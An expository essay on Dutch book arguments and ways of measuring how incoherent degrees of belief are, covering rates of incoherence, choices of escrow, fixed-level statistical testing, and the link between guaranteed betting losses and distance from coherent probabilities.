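# Degrees of incoherence in beliefs and preferences, and how much an incoherent agent can be made to lose

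## What does it mean for degrees of belief to be incoherent, and why measure by how much?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Many philosophers and statisticians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, a view called probabilism. The three main laws are that no proposition has a probability below 0, that a tautology has probability 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Credences are coherent if they all fit a single probability distribution over the possible worlds, and incoherent if they fit none. A possible world is one complete way of settling which propositions are true.

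The best-known argument for probabilism is that an opponent can guarantee a profit from an incoherent agent, one whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, by betting only at prices the agent considers fair. Frank Ramsey remarked, almost in passing, that someone could make a book against such an agent, and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea into a theory in the 1930s. For a long time, people used the argument only to test whether an agent was coherent. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have studied how incoherent a given agent is, how much an opponent can take, and whether slight faults in the credences go with slight losses.

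### Credences as prices

A bet on a proposition with stake $S$ pays $S$ if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence $p$ considers $pS$ a fair price and will take either side of the bet at that price. At credence 0.7 and a stake of ten dollars, the price is seven dollars. The buyer gains three dollars if the proposition is true and loses seven if it is false. Selling the bet means betting against the proposition, and is the same as buying it with a negative stake. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, model this betting as a zero-sum game between a Bookie (the agent) and a Gambler (the opponent). The Bookie posts prices first, and the Gambler then picks the size and sign of every stake.

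An agent might have credence 0.5 in a proposition q and 0.6 in not-q. Neither credence is faulty on its own. The opponent sells the agent a one-dollar bet on q and another on not-q.

| Agent's net result, in dollars | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on q, price 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Bet on not-q, price 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both bets | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent has paid 1.10 dollars for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose the agent money in every world. The sure loss is the least the agent can lose in any world, which here is ten cents. If the two credences had summed to less than 1, the opponent would have bought the bets instead of selling them.

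The opponent must balance the stakes to guarantee a loss. With one dollar on q and 1.50 on not-q, the agent loses 40 cents if q is true but gains ten if it is false, so there is no Dutch book. Multiplying balanced stakes by a thousand multiplies the sure loss by a thousand without changing the agent's beliefs. A loss in dollars therefore can't measure the degree of incoherence by itself, so Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide it by an escrow, a sum set aside to cover the bets.

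Violations of the other laws are just as easy to exploit. If the agent has credence 0.9 in a tautology, the opponent buys a one-dollar bet on it from the agent for 90 cents and collects the dollar. If the agent has credences 0.3 and 0.4 in two incompatible propositions but only 0.6 in "one or the other", the agent buys bets on the first two for 70 cents and sells a bet on the third for 60. The agent must pay out on the third bet anything it collects on the first two, so it loses ten cents whatever happens.

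By de Finetti's theorem, any set of credences is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. One half of the theorem gives a way to exploit an incoherent agent. The other half is that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any sum of the bets. The sum therefore can't be negative in every world. The argument for probabilism needs this second half, because avoiding a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent if coherent agents faced one too.

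### The shape of the coherent set

De Finetti also had a geometrical way of seeing the theorem, which a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), sets out. Write the agent's credences in $n$ propositions as a point $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_n)$. Each possible world $w$ is a point as well, with a 1 for every proposition true in that world and a 0 for every false one. If the stakes are $S = (S_1, \ldots, S_n)$, the agent pays $S \cdot c$ for the bets (multiply the matching entries and add up) and receives $S \cdot w$. The net result is

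$$S \cdot (w - c),$$

and a Dutch book is a choice of $S$ that makes this negative for every $w$. Adding up the prices this way does assume that an agent who would pay $x$ for one bet and $y$ for another would pay $x + y$ for the pair.

The coherent points form the convex hull of the worlds, which is the set of all averages of the truth-value assignments, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. Suppose $c$ lies outside the hull, and let $c^*$ be the nearest point of the hull. The opponent sets the stakes to $S = c - c^*$, which points from the hull to $c$. The direction from $c$ to any world makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with $S$, so the agent's net result is negative in every world. For the credences 0.5 and 0.6, the nearest coherent point is (0.45, 0.55) and the stakes are 0.05 each, which is the balanced book from the table on a smaller scale. If $c$ lies inside the hull, no stakes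 guarantee a loss, because in any direction the opponent chooses, the agent either gains in some world or breaks even in all of them.

If exactly one of three events will happen, such as a win by one of three candidates for an office, the worlds are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The three credences can be plotted as distances along the three edges that meet at the corner of a room. The coherent set is then the flat triangle whose vertices lie one metre along each edge, and the coordinates of every point on it sum to 1. Credences that sum to less than 1 lie between the triangle and the corner, while those that sum to more lie beyond the triangle. Schervish and colleagues give the example (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), which sums to 1.5 and so lies well beyond the triangle.

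### Doubts about the prices

All of this reads a credence as a price at which the agent would bet either way, and there are well-known reasons to resist that reading. An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent sharp enough to find the book. People don't value every dollar equally, and many would not buy and sell at the same price. (C. A. B. Smith dealt with that last point in 1961 by letting the agent post separate buying and selling prices, and a version of de Finetti's theorem survives, with a set of distributions in place of one.)

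An opponent who reversed the bets would instead give the incoherent agent a sure gain, and Alan Hájek uses this to construct a mirror-image "Czech Book" argument for violating the laws of probability. To repair the original argument, he assumes that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent then also takes any bet that can only win, so incoherence loses its apparent advantage.

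These objections count strongly against the claim that incoherent people will go broke, but much less against using a sure loss to diagnose incoherence, because whether a Dutch book exists at given prices is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on anyone offering the bets.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

De Finetti's theorem divides credences into coherent and incoherent, and the incoherent class is enormous. Suppose one agent's credences in the three candidates are one third each, rounded to two decimals. They sum to 0.99, so the agent is incoherent. A second agent rounds to ten decimals, so the credences sum to 0.9999999999, and this agent is incoherent too. At stakes of a million dollars on each candidate, the first agent loses ten thousand dollars for sure and the second a hundredth of a cent. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and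 Kadane (2019) ask, "Are these two equally defective?" They ask the same about classical statistical methods, some of which correspond to no Bayesian model.

Logic and mathematics raise a harder problem. The sixth decimal of pi is 2, and mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the hull is a single point. An agent who remembers only 3.14159 and gives each possible next digit a credence of 0.1 is therefore incoherent, even though the ten credences sum to 1. The opponent buys the one-dollar bet on 2 for ten cents and gains 90 cents without risk.

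The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967. A person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, which Savage thought "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox.

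Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two existing ways of answering Savage and find both inadequate. One is to require agents to respect only part of logic. Garber, for instance, proposed in 1983 to hold agents only to the logic of connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Seidenfeld and colleagues object that ordinary uncertainty about mathematics doesn't match any of these weaker sets of rules, and that the proposals don't explain how such an agent should make decisions.

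The other answer borrows a device from the statistician I. J. Good, an assistant who withholds information when told to. The assistant draws random points in a circle and reports only how often they land in a certain region, without revealing that the region is an inscribed square. The true frequency is 2/π, but the statistician can treat it as an unknown proportion and estimate it with perfectly coherent credences. In their illustration, after $10^{16}$ draws the statistician's credence that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 is at least 0.999. But the statistician first needs the right substitute quantity, and it is unclear how someone who is merely unsure about pi would specify one. They propose instead to leave the agent incoherent and measure how incoherent the agent is.

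Philosophers such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had argued that appeals to ideal rationality leave probabilism either irrelevant or implausible. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, concedes that coherence is not an absolute requirement but defends it as an ideal that agents can approximate better or worse. He compares such an agent to a machinist who is given a specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but the specification still determines which of two imperfect parts is better, and it gives the machinist a reason to improve when better tools arrive.

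I find no fault in the comparison as far as it goes, but it leaves most of the work undone.

A rounder part is clearly better because it fits its housing better and wears more slowly. For credences, we first have to define "closer to coherent" and then show what an agent gains by being closer. Zynda offers one ordering, and the betting approach leads to different ones.

The choice of measure already matters for the credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2). If the opponent sells the agent a one-dollar bet on each candidate, the agent pays 1.50 dollars and gets one dollar back, a sure loss of 50 cents. If the opponent leaves out the third candidate, the agent pays 1.30 dollars and gets back at most one dollar, a sure loss of at least 30 cents. The first set of bets takes more money, but Schervish and colleagues calculate that the second earns the opponent more per dollar put at risk. Measures of distance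 from coherence also give different figures. To become coherent, the agent has to shift the three credences by 0.5 in total, but doesn't have to shift any one of them by more than about 0.17.

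## How can a guaranteed betting loss be turned into a degree of incoherence?

The sure loss grows with the stakes, which is why Schervish and colleagues divide it by an escrow. They treat each bet as an investment, and the escrow is the sum invested. For bets $Y_1, \ldots, Y_n$ with sure loss $G$ and escrow $e$, the ratio is

$$H(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n) = \frac{G(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n)}{e(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n)}.$$

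The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio the opponent can reach by choosing the bets. For a coherent agent it is zero.

The escrow has to be calculated from the bets one at a time, as though each could go badly on its own, rather than from the most a player could lose on the whole set. The agent with credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) in the three candidates loses 50 cents on the three one-dollar bets whoever wins, so the agent's worst total loss is also 50 cents. With that as the escrow, the ratio of loss to escrow is 1, and it would be 1 for any other balanced book, even one that took a hundredth of a cent from the agent. Using the opponent's worst total loss instead would mean dividing by zero, because the opponent can't lose.

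### Which sums can serve as an escrow

Let $Z_i$ be the escrow for the $i$th bet by itself and $f(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ the escrow for the set. Seidenfeld and colleagues impose seven conditions:

1. The escrow for a single bet is the most the player can lose on it.
2. The total depends only on the separate escrows.
3. Multiplying every separate escrow by a positive number multiplies the total by the same number.
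4. The order of the bets makes no difference.
5. Raising a separate escrow never lowers the total, and the total has no jumps.
6. A bet with an escrow of zero adds nothing.
7. The total is at most the sum of the separate escrows.

Condition 3 deals with the original problem, since the loss and the escrow now grow together. The other conditions confine the total to a definite range. Suppose three bets have separate escrows of 60, 70 and 20 cents. The 70-cent bet alone needs 70 cents. Adding two bets with no escrow leaves the total at 70, and raising their escrows from zero to 60 and 20 can't lower it. Nor can the total exceed the sum, 1.50 dollars. In general,

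$$\max_i Z_i \;\le\; f(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \;\le\; \sum_i Z_i.$$

The sum and the maximum of the escrows both satisfy all seven conditions, as do many formulas between them, such as the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing the same loss by a larger escrow gives a lower rate, so for any set of bets the sum gives the lowest rate and the maximum the highest. With $n$ equal escrows the sum is $n$ times the maximum, so for an agent with thousands of credences the choice of formula can matter more than anything else in the definition.

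### Whose money is at risk

Condition 1 refers to "the player" without saying which one. If the agent buys a one-dollar bet at a credence of 0.6, the agent can lose 60 cents and the opponent 40. If the opponent reverses the bet, the agent can lose 40 cents and the opponent 60. Either way, the two possible losses add up to the stake.

If the escrow is the agent's exposure, the result is the agent's guaranteed rate of loss. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, explains that because an agent's resources are finite and becoming coherent often takes resources, it helps to know what fraction of them the incoherence puts at risk. If the escrow is the opponent's exposure, the result is the opponent's guaranteed rate of gain, much like a return on capital. The 1998 preprint by Schervish and colleagues suggests arbitrage in financial markets as one application.

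A third option is to drop condition 1 and use the size of the stake as the escrow for each bet, whichever side the agent takes. Seidenfeld and colleagues call this the neutral escrow. Adding up the stakes gives the neutral/sum rate, and taking the largest gives the neutral/max rate. They use the neutral escrow for credences that are faulty on their own, such as uncertainty about a mathematical fact. If a quantity has the same value $c$ in every possible world and the agent prices it at $p$, the neutral rate for that price is $|c - p|$. Unlike the rates based on exposure, it changes smoothly as the price changes.

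The two neutral rates differ widely for someone who gives each possible sixth decimal of pi a credence of 0.1. The decimal is 2, so that credence is too low by 0.9, and the other nine are each too high by 0.1. Under neutral/sum, the opponent does best to bet on the digit 2 alone, for a rate of 0.9, because adding bets on the other digits would lower the rate. Under neutral/max, the extra bets don't increase the escrow as long as none has a larger stake than the bet on 2, so the opponent makes all ten bets and the rate is 1.8. One objection to neutral/sum is that it ignores smaller errors, like the nine here, when there is a much larger one.

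### When exactly one of several events will happen

Suppose that exactly one of $n$ events will happen and that each credence $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so that none is faulty by itself. Let the credences sum to $q$, with $q > 1$. If the escrow is the sum of the agent's exposures, the highest rate is

$$\frac{q-1}{q},$$

and the opponent reaches it by selling the agent bets with equal stakes on all the events.

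The proof takes only a few lines. Let the stakes be $S_i \ge 0$, with $M$ the largest of them. The agent pays $\sum S_i p_i$, which is also its total exposure, and gets back at most $M$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\sum S_i p_i - M}{\sum S_i p_i} = 1 - \frac{M}{\sum S_i p_i}.$$

For a given $M$, the opponent increases this by raising every stake to $M$, which makes the sum $Mq$ and the ratio $1 - 1/q$. Also buying some bets from the agent wouldn't help the opponent, because in the world where the agent does best, the agent would keep the price of those bets without paying out on them. The agent's exposure would also be larger.

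If the credences sum to $r < 1$, the opponent instead buys a one-dollar bet on every event. The agent collects $r$ dollars and pays out one, so it loses $1 - r$. On each separate bet it could lose $1 - p_i$, and these exposures add up to $n - r$. The rate is

$$\frac{1-r}{n-r}.$$

Seidenfeld and colleagues state both results for agents who post separate buying and selling prices, where $q$ is the sum of the buying prices and $r$ is the sum of the selling prices. An agent is incoherent only if $q$ is above 1 or $r$ is below 1, so a wide enough gap between buying and selling prices protects the agent from incoherence.

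Under these formulas, the number of events affects the rate for a shortfall but not for an excess. Credences that sum to 1.1 have a rate of 0.09 however many events there are. Credences that sum to 0.9 also have a rate of 0.09 when there are two events, but only 0.011 when there are ten, because condition 2 requires the agent to set money aside for all ten bets even though only one can pay out. The difference seems to come more from the bookkeeping than from the beliefs. If the loss is measured against the opponent's escrow instead, the rate for a shortfall is $(1-r)/r$, or 0.11 in this example, for any number of events.

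Under the opponent's escrow it is the case of $q > 1$ that becomes complicated, because the opponent may do better by ignoring some of the events. Selling the agent one more one-dollar bet at credence $p$ adds $p$ to the sure loss and $1 - p$ to the opponent's exposure. If the ratio of these two additions is lower than the rate so far, the extra bet drags the rate down. The opponent should therefore work through the events from the highest credence to the lowest and stop after the first $k$ of them for which

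$$\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest credences} \;\ge\; 1 + (k-1) \times \text{the next credence}.$$

If the stopping condition is never met, the opponent bets on all the candidates. At (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), the two highest credences sum to 1.3, which is more than $1 + 0.2$, so the opponent stops at two. If the third credence were 0.3, betting on that candidate would make no difference to the result, and if it were 0.4, the opponent would bet on all three.

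The same comparison gives the rate under each escrow. Each fraction in the table is the sure loss divided by the escrow, both in dollars, for one-dollar stakes.

| Escrow | First two candidates | Added by the third bet | All three | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's exposure, summed | 0.30 / 1.30 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 1/3 |
| Opponent's exposure, summed | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 3/7 |
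| Neutral/sum | 0.30 / 2.00 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 3.00 | 1/6 |
| Neutral/max | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 0 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 1/2 |

So one set of credences has four rates, and the highest is three times the lowest. Using the square root of the sum of the squared stakes would give a fifth rate, about 0.29. The opponent leaves out the third candidate only under the opponent's escrow, but would also do so under neutral/sum if the credence in that candidate were below 0.15. Each neutral rate also equals a distance from the nearest coherent credences, which gives it a meaning apart from betting.

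### Incoherent credences as the edge of a coherent set

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, interpret the opponent's rate in terms of coherent beliefs by connecting it with ε-contamination. Statisticians use ε-contamination when they only partly trust a probability distribution. They give that distribution a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ and allow any distribution for the remaining $\varepsilon$. This produces a set of coherent distributions, in which each event has a lowest and a highest probability.

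Credences that sum to $r < 1$ are exactly the lowest probabilities in such a set, with $\varepsilon = 1 - r$. The opponent's rate, $(1-r)/r$, is then $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. In this case the degree of incoherence measures how much contamination a coherent person would have to allow to have those credences as lower limits.

Credences that sum to more than 1 can be the highest probabilities in a set of this kind, but only if each is at least $\varepsilon$. With three events the highest probabilities sum to $1 + 2\varepsilon$, so a sum of 1.5 requires $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The credences (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) fit, and the opponent's rate against them is $0.25/0.75$, or 1/3. The credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) have the same sum but don't fit, because 0.2 is less than 0.25. The opponent does better by leaving out the third candidate exactly when its credence is less than $\varepsilon$.

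Earlier work by Robert Nau gives the agent's rate a similar interpretation. Schervish and colleagues describe his framework as flexible and say it contains their rate of loss as a special case. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities* (1989), Nau has a decision maker state lower limits for probabilities and give each a confidence weight between 0 and 1. The weights correspond to limits on the stakes she will accept. A probability distribution scores 1 if it respects all the stated limits, and less in proportion to its worst weighted violation. If the limits are incoherent, no distribution scores 1.

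If the limits are (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) and each has full confidence, the best-scoring distribution is about (0.40, 0.47, 0.13), in which each number is two thirds of the stated limit. Its score is 2/3, and the agent's rate of loss is the remaining 1/3. The score and the rate of loss are related because finding a distribution that fits the agent's prices is a linear programming problem, meaning one with linear constraints and a linear objective, and every such problem has a companion called its dual. Nau (1981) showed in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* that the dual here is the search for bets that win in every world. Nau was more interested in repairing inconsistent judgments and testing how much a decision depended on them than in producing an index of incoherence.

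### Setting new prices from an incoherent position

Someone may know that their credences are incoherent, be unable to fix them, and still have to price a new bet. They can at least look for prices that won't increase their degree of incoherence.

Let the credences in the $n$ events sum to $s < 1$. A ticket pays $x_i$ if event $i$ happens, with $x_1$ the smallest payment and $x_n$ the largest. Write $\mu = \sum p_i x_i$, which would be the ticket's expected value if the credences were coherent. Schervish and colleagues prove that a price $p_X$ leaves the opponent's best rate of gain where it was exactly when

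$$\mu + (1-s)\,x_1 \;\le\; p_X \;\le\; \mu + (1-s)\,x_n.$$

The agent has left $1 - s$ of its credence unassigned. Assigning all of this credence to the worst outcome gives the lowest acceptable price, and assigning it all to the best outcome gives the highest. A coherent agent has no unassigned credence, so $\mu$ is the only price that keeps its rate at zero.

Suppose the credences in candidates A, B and C are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a ticket pays nothing if A wins, 10 dollars if B wins and 20 dollars if C wins. Then $\mu$ is 10 dollars, and the acceptable prices run from 10 to 12 dollars. Under the agent's escrow, they run only from 10.50 to 11.50 dollars. The lower limit comes from spreading the unassigned credence of 0.1 evenly over every outcome except the best, and the upper limit from spreading it evenly over every outcome except the worst.

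An agent that only multiplied and added would price the ticket at ten dollars, which would be a mistake as measured by its own escrow. The opponent could buy the ticket for ten dollars, a twenty-dollar bet on A for six and a ten-dollar bet on B for two. The agent would collect 18 dollars and pay out 20 whoever won. Its exposures on the three bets are 10, 14 and 8 dollars, so its rate is 2/32, or about 0.063, up from 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, before it priced the ticket.

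Called-off bets are a special case. Take a one-dollar bet on B against C that is off if A wins. It is the same as a ticket that pays one dollar if B wins, nothing if C wins, and the price $p$ back if A wins. With credences $a$, $b$ and $c$, Bayes' rule would give a coherent agent the price

$$p = \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

An incoherent agent can do the same division, and Schervish and colleagues call the result a pseudo-Bayes price. To see that it always qualifies under the opponent's escrow when the credences sum to less than 1, note that $\mu = ap + b$ and that $b = p(b+c)$. Therefore

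$$p - \mu = p - ap - p(b+c) = (1-s)\,p.$$

Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the price exceeds $\mu$ by an amount between 0 and $1 - s$, as the condition requires. In the example the pseudo-Bayes price is 1/3. It also passes the corresponding test under the agent's escrow, whether the three credences sum to more or less than 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule can appeal to incoherent agents too.

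This result gives the agent a reason to find the Bayesian price acceptable but none, so far, to prefer it, because any price from 2/7 to 3/7 also leaves the opponent's rate unchanged in this example. The agent also sets its price for a called-off bet before learning that A has lost. Whether it should adopt that number as its credence afterward is a separate question, and Seidenfeld and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

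They also have a separate result about learning. An agent starts with a pseudo-prior, which assigns initial weights to the possible values of an unknown quantity. These weights may be incoherent, but they don't rule out any value. The agent's credences about the data, given each possible value, are coherent and differ from one value to another. It updates on repeated independent observations using the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. With probability 1, its pseudo-posterior concentrates on the true value and its neutral rate of incoherence converges to zero.

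This is their answer to Savage's question about the digits of pi. An agent can make the same random draws from the circle as Good's assistant while knowing that the true proportion is 2/π, with nothing hidden from it. Because 2/π is a constant, any other estimate is incoherent, and its degree of incoherence equals the size of the error. Both shrink as the draws accumulate. The neutral escrow is essential here. If the sure loss were divided by the agent's own exposure instead, the ratio would stay at 1 however small the error, because the agent's exposure on a mispriced constant equals its sure loss.

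It is a limit theorem, though, and gives no rate of convergence. Random sampling is a very slow way to find a decimal digit of pi, and Savage was worried about how much computation is needed. The theorem also requires coherent credences about the data, so it doesn't cover an agent who is confused about what the draws would show.

### Statistical tests at a fixed 5 per cent level

In many sciences, researchers reject a null hypothesis when the data would be improbable enough if it were true. By convention, they often set the chance of rejecting a true null at 5 per cent, whatever the sample size. Statisticians have long known that this convention conflicts with maximising expected utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, used it as a case study for distinguishing slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

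In the simplest version, a measurement has a normal distribution whose mean is 0 if the null hypothesis is true and 1 if the alternative is true. Its standard deviation σ is smaller for larger samples. A test has a chance α of rejecting a true null and a chance β of keeping a false one. For a given sample size, lowering α raises β. Seidenfeld and colleagues tabulate the figures below for the best available tests.

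| | Small sample (σ = 1.333) | Large sample (σ = 0.333) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for both | α = 0.05, β = 0.814 | α = 0.05, β = 0.088 | α = 0.05, β = 0.451 |
| Levels of 7% and 3% | α = 0.07, β = 0.766 | α = 0.03, β = 0.131 | α = 0.05, β = 0.449 |

If a coin toss decides which sample the researcher gets, the second policy has the same overall chance of rejecting a true null and a lower chance of keeping a false one. David Cox made the underlying point in 1958.

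Schervish and colleagues need bets to measure the incoherence, but a classical statistician won't quote odds on a hypothesis, so they take the bets from preferences between tests. The risk of a test is its expected loss. If each kind of error brings a loss of one unit, the risk is α when the null is true and β when it is false. A statistician who prefers the 5 per cent test to another test would rather bear its risk than the other's, and should therefore agree to pay out the risk of the 5 per cent test in exchange for receiving the risk of the other.

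With the small sample and the 7 per cent test, this trade gains the statistician 0.02 if the null is true and loses 0.048 if it is false. This is equivalent to buying a bet on the null with a stake of 0.068 at a price of 0.71 per unit. With the large sample and the 3 per cent test, the statistician loses 0.02 if the null is true and gains 0.043 if it is false, which is equivalent to selling a bet on the null at 0.68 per unit. Because the statistician buys at a higher price than they sell, the opponent can guarantee them a loss. If the opponent scales up the second trade by about 1.08 so that the stakes match, the statistician loses about 0.0016 under either hypothesis, roughly 2 per cent of the statistician's exposure.

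Levels closer to the conventional one are more profitable. For the 6 and 4 per cent tests, the implied prices are about 0.71 and 0.64, and the rate is nearly 7 per cent. The fixed level thus corresponds to a credence in the null that changes with sample size, although sample size is no evidence for or against the null. Schervish and colleagues prove that if no single prior makes both tests optimal, some combination of trades gives a sure loss.

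Malinsky doubts that this gives a working scientist any reason to change. He objects to the multiplier, which is 1.08 in the example. A multiplier makes sense for bets because one can buy any number of units, but nobody runs a test 1.08 times, and repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing. One could instead read the multipliers as the probabilities with which a randomising device selects each test. But then the argument depends on whether the tests that might have been run matter to the evidence from the one that was, which statisticians dispute. Malinsky accepts the theorem as a way to calculate rates of incoherence, which is all that Schervish and colleagues set out to do with it.

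He then makes the argument without betting. A researcher who tests both samples can add up the risks. Under the 5 per cent convention, the two values of α total 0.10 and the two values of β total 0.902. With levels of 7 and 3 per cent, the totals are 0.10 and 0.897. Anyone who prefers lower risk and is willing to apply that preference to a series of tests should therefore reject the convention. This argument requires no prior probabilities, coin tosses or multipliers. It is more persuasive than the sure loss as advice to a scientist, but on its own it again gives only a yes-or-no verdict, with no scale for comparing bad conventions.

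The remedy is to lower α as the sample grows. Malinsky cites a 2008 paper by Scott Berry and Kert Viele on how to calculate the right α for normal distributions. He sees the same fault in particle physics, where journals generally accept claims to have observed a new particle only at the "five sigma" level (an α of about 3 in 10 million), however many years of data the experiment has collected.

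## How is the guaranteed loss related to distance from coherence, and which measure should be used?

For the credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), the neutral/sum rate is 1/6, which equals the smallest change that makes the agent coherent when we measure the largest change to any one credence. The neutral/max rate is 1/2, which equals the smallest such change when we measure the total across all three. For every set of credences, each limit on the opponent's stakes has a matching measure of distance, and the most an opponent can take within that limit equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones.

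### Three distances

Write $c$ for the agent's credences in $n$ propositions and $p$ for some coherent credences in the same propositions. The absolute distance between them is the sum of the gaps, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the maximum distance is the largest single gap:

$$\|c-p\|_1 = \sum_i |c_i - p_i|, \qquad \|c-p\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - p_i)^2}, \qquad \|c-p\|_\infty = \max_i |c_i - p_i|.$$

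The distance to coherence is the smallest value that any coherent $p$ gives.

For the absolute distance, the agent in the example can divide the reduction of 0.5 among its credences in any way, so (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) are both nearest coherent points. For the maximum distance, the nearest point lowers every credence by 1/6, to about (0.43, 0.53, 0.03). That point is also the nearest in Euclidean distance, at $\sqrt{3 \times (1/6)^2}$, or about 0.289.

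Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, gives the general rule for the Euclidean case when exactly one of the propositions is true: find how far the sum of the credences is from 1, and divide the correction equally among them. (The rule needs adjusting if it would push a credence below zero. The nearest coherent point to (0.9, 0.9, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0).)

### Why the largest sure loss is a distance

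With stakes $S$, the agent loses $S \cdot (c - w)$ in world $w$. Suppose the opponent may choose any stakes whose size $\|S\|$ is at most 1. "Size" can mean the total of the stakes, as in neutral/sum, or the largest stake, as in neutral/max. Setting the limit at 1 has the same effect as dividing by the escrow, because the loss and the escrow grow together. The most the opponent can guarantee is

$$L(c) = \max_{\|S\| \le 1} \; \min_{w} \; S \cdot (c - w).$$

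The agent's sure loss can't exceed the distance from $c$ to the nearest coherent point, and proving this half of the result needs no special theorem. Any coherent $p$ is a weighted average of worlds, so $S \cdot (c - p)$ is a weighted average of the agent's losses in those worlds. The sure loss is the smallest of the agent's losses, so it can't exceed this average. If no stake is above one dollar, the average is at most the sum of the gaps between $c$ and $p$. If the stakes total at most one dollar, it is at most the largest gap. These bounds hold for every coherent $p$, including the nearest one.

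It remains to show that some set of bets takes the full distance. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, in four steps.

1. In the formula for $L(c)$, let $p$ range over the whole coherent set $C$ in place of the worlds $w$. The minimum stays the same, because an average of losses is never below the smallest loss.

2. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The minimax theorem allows this when the payoff is linear in each side's choice and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. The coherent set and the set of permitted stakes both qualify, so

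$$\max_{\|S\| \le 1} \; \min_{p \in C} \; S \cdot (c - p) \;=\; \min_{p \in C} \; \max_{\|S\| \le 1} \; S \cdot (c - p).$$

3. Find the opponent's best stakes for a fixed $p$. If the limit is on the total, the opponent puts the whole dollar on the proposition with the largest gap and takes $\max_i |c_i - p_i|$. If the limit is on each stake, the opponent bets a full dollar on every proposition, for or against according to the direction of the gap, and takes $\sum_i |c_i - p_i|$. If the limit is on the square root of the sum of the squared stakes, the best stakes are proportional to the gaps, and the opponent takes the Euclidean distance.

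4. Choose the coherent $p$ that makes this amount smallest. By definition, that smallest amount is the distance to coherence.

The swap is the key step because it lets the opponent choose stakes knowing $p$. The opponent then only has to exploit the gaps, rather than find stakes that win in every world at once. The distance in step 3 is measured by the dual of the norm that limits the stakes. The table gives the best stakes against (0.6, 0.7, 0.2).

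| Limit of 1 on | Matching distance | Stake on each candidate | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the stakes (neutral/sum) | Maximum | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Root of the sum of squares | Euclidean | 0.577 | 0.289 |
| Each stake (neutral/max) | Absolute | 1 | 1/2 |

De Bona and Finger (2015) proved the equivalence for the two neutral rates in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. Computer scientists had used distances to grade inconsistent databases of probabilities, while philosophers and statisticians had used Dutch books to grade incoherent agents, and neither group had made much use of the other's work. De Bona reports in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, that critics had called the distances merely geometrical. The betting losses give the distances a meaning, and the distances provide an efficient way to calculate the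 losses. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the minimax proof for a limit on total stakes in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

The same proof covers escrows based on exposure, provided that every credence lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the permitted stakes still form a convex set. Only the measure of distance changes. Under the agent's summed exposure, lowering a credence from $c_i$ to $p_i$ counts as $(c_i - p_i)/c_i$, the fraction by which it falls. The nearest point is the one given by Nau's method, with every credence cut by a third, so the rate is 1/3. Under the opponent's summed exposure, the same change counts as $(c_i - p_i)/(1 - c_i)$, and the nearest point is about (0.43, 0.57, 0), at a distance of 3/7.

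### The linear program

Both neutral rates are solutions to linear programs, so standard software can find them. For neutral/sum, split each stake into a bet for the proposition and a bet against it, $S_i = S_i^+ - S_i^-$, with neither part negative. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & t \\
\text{subject to } \; & \sum_i (S_i^+ - S_i^-)(c_i - w_i) \ge t \quad \text{for every world } w, \\
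& \sum_i (S_i^+ + S_i^-) \le 1, \qquad S_i^+, S_i^- \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

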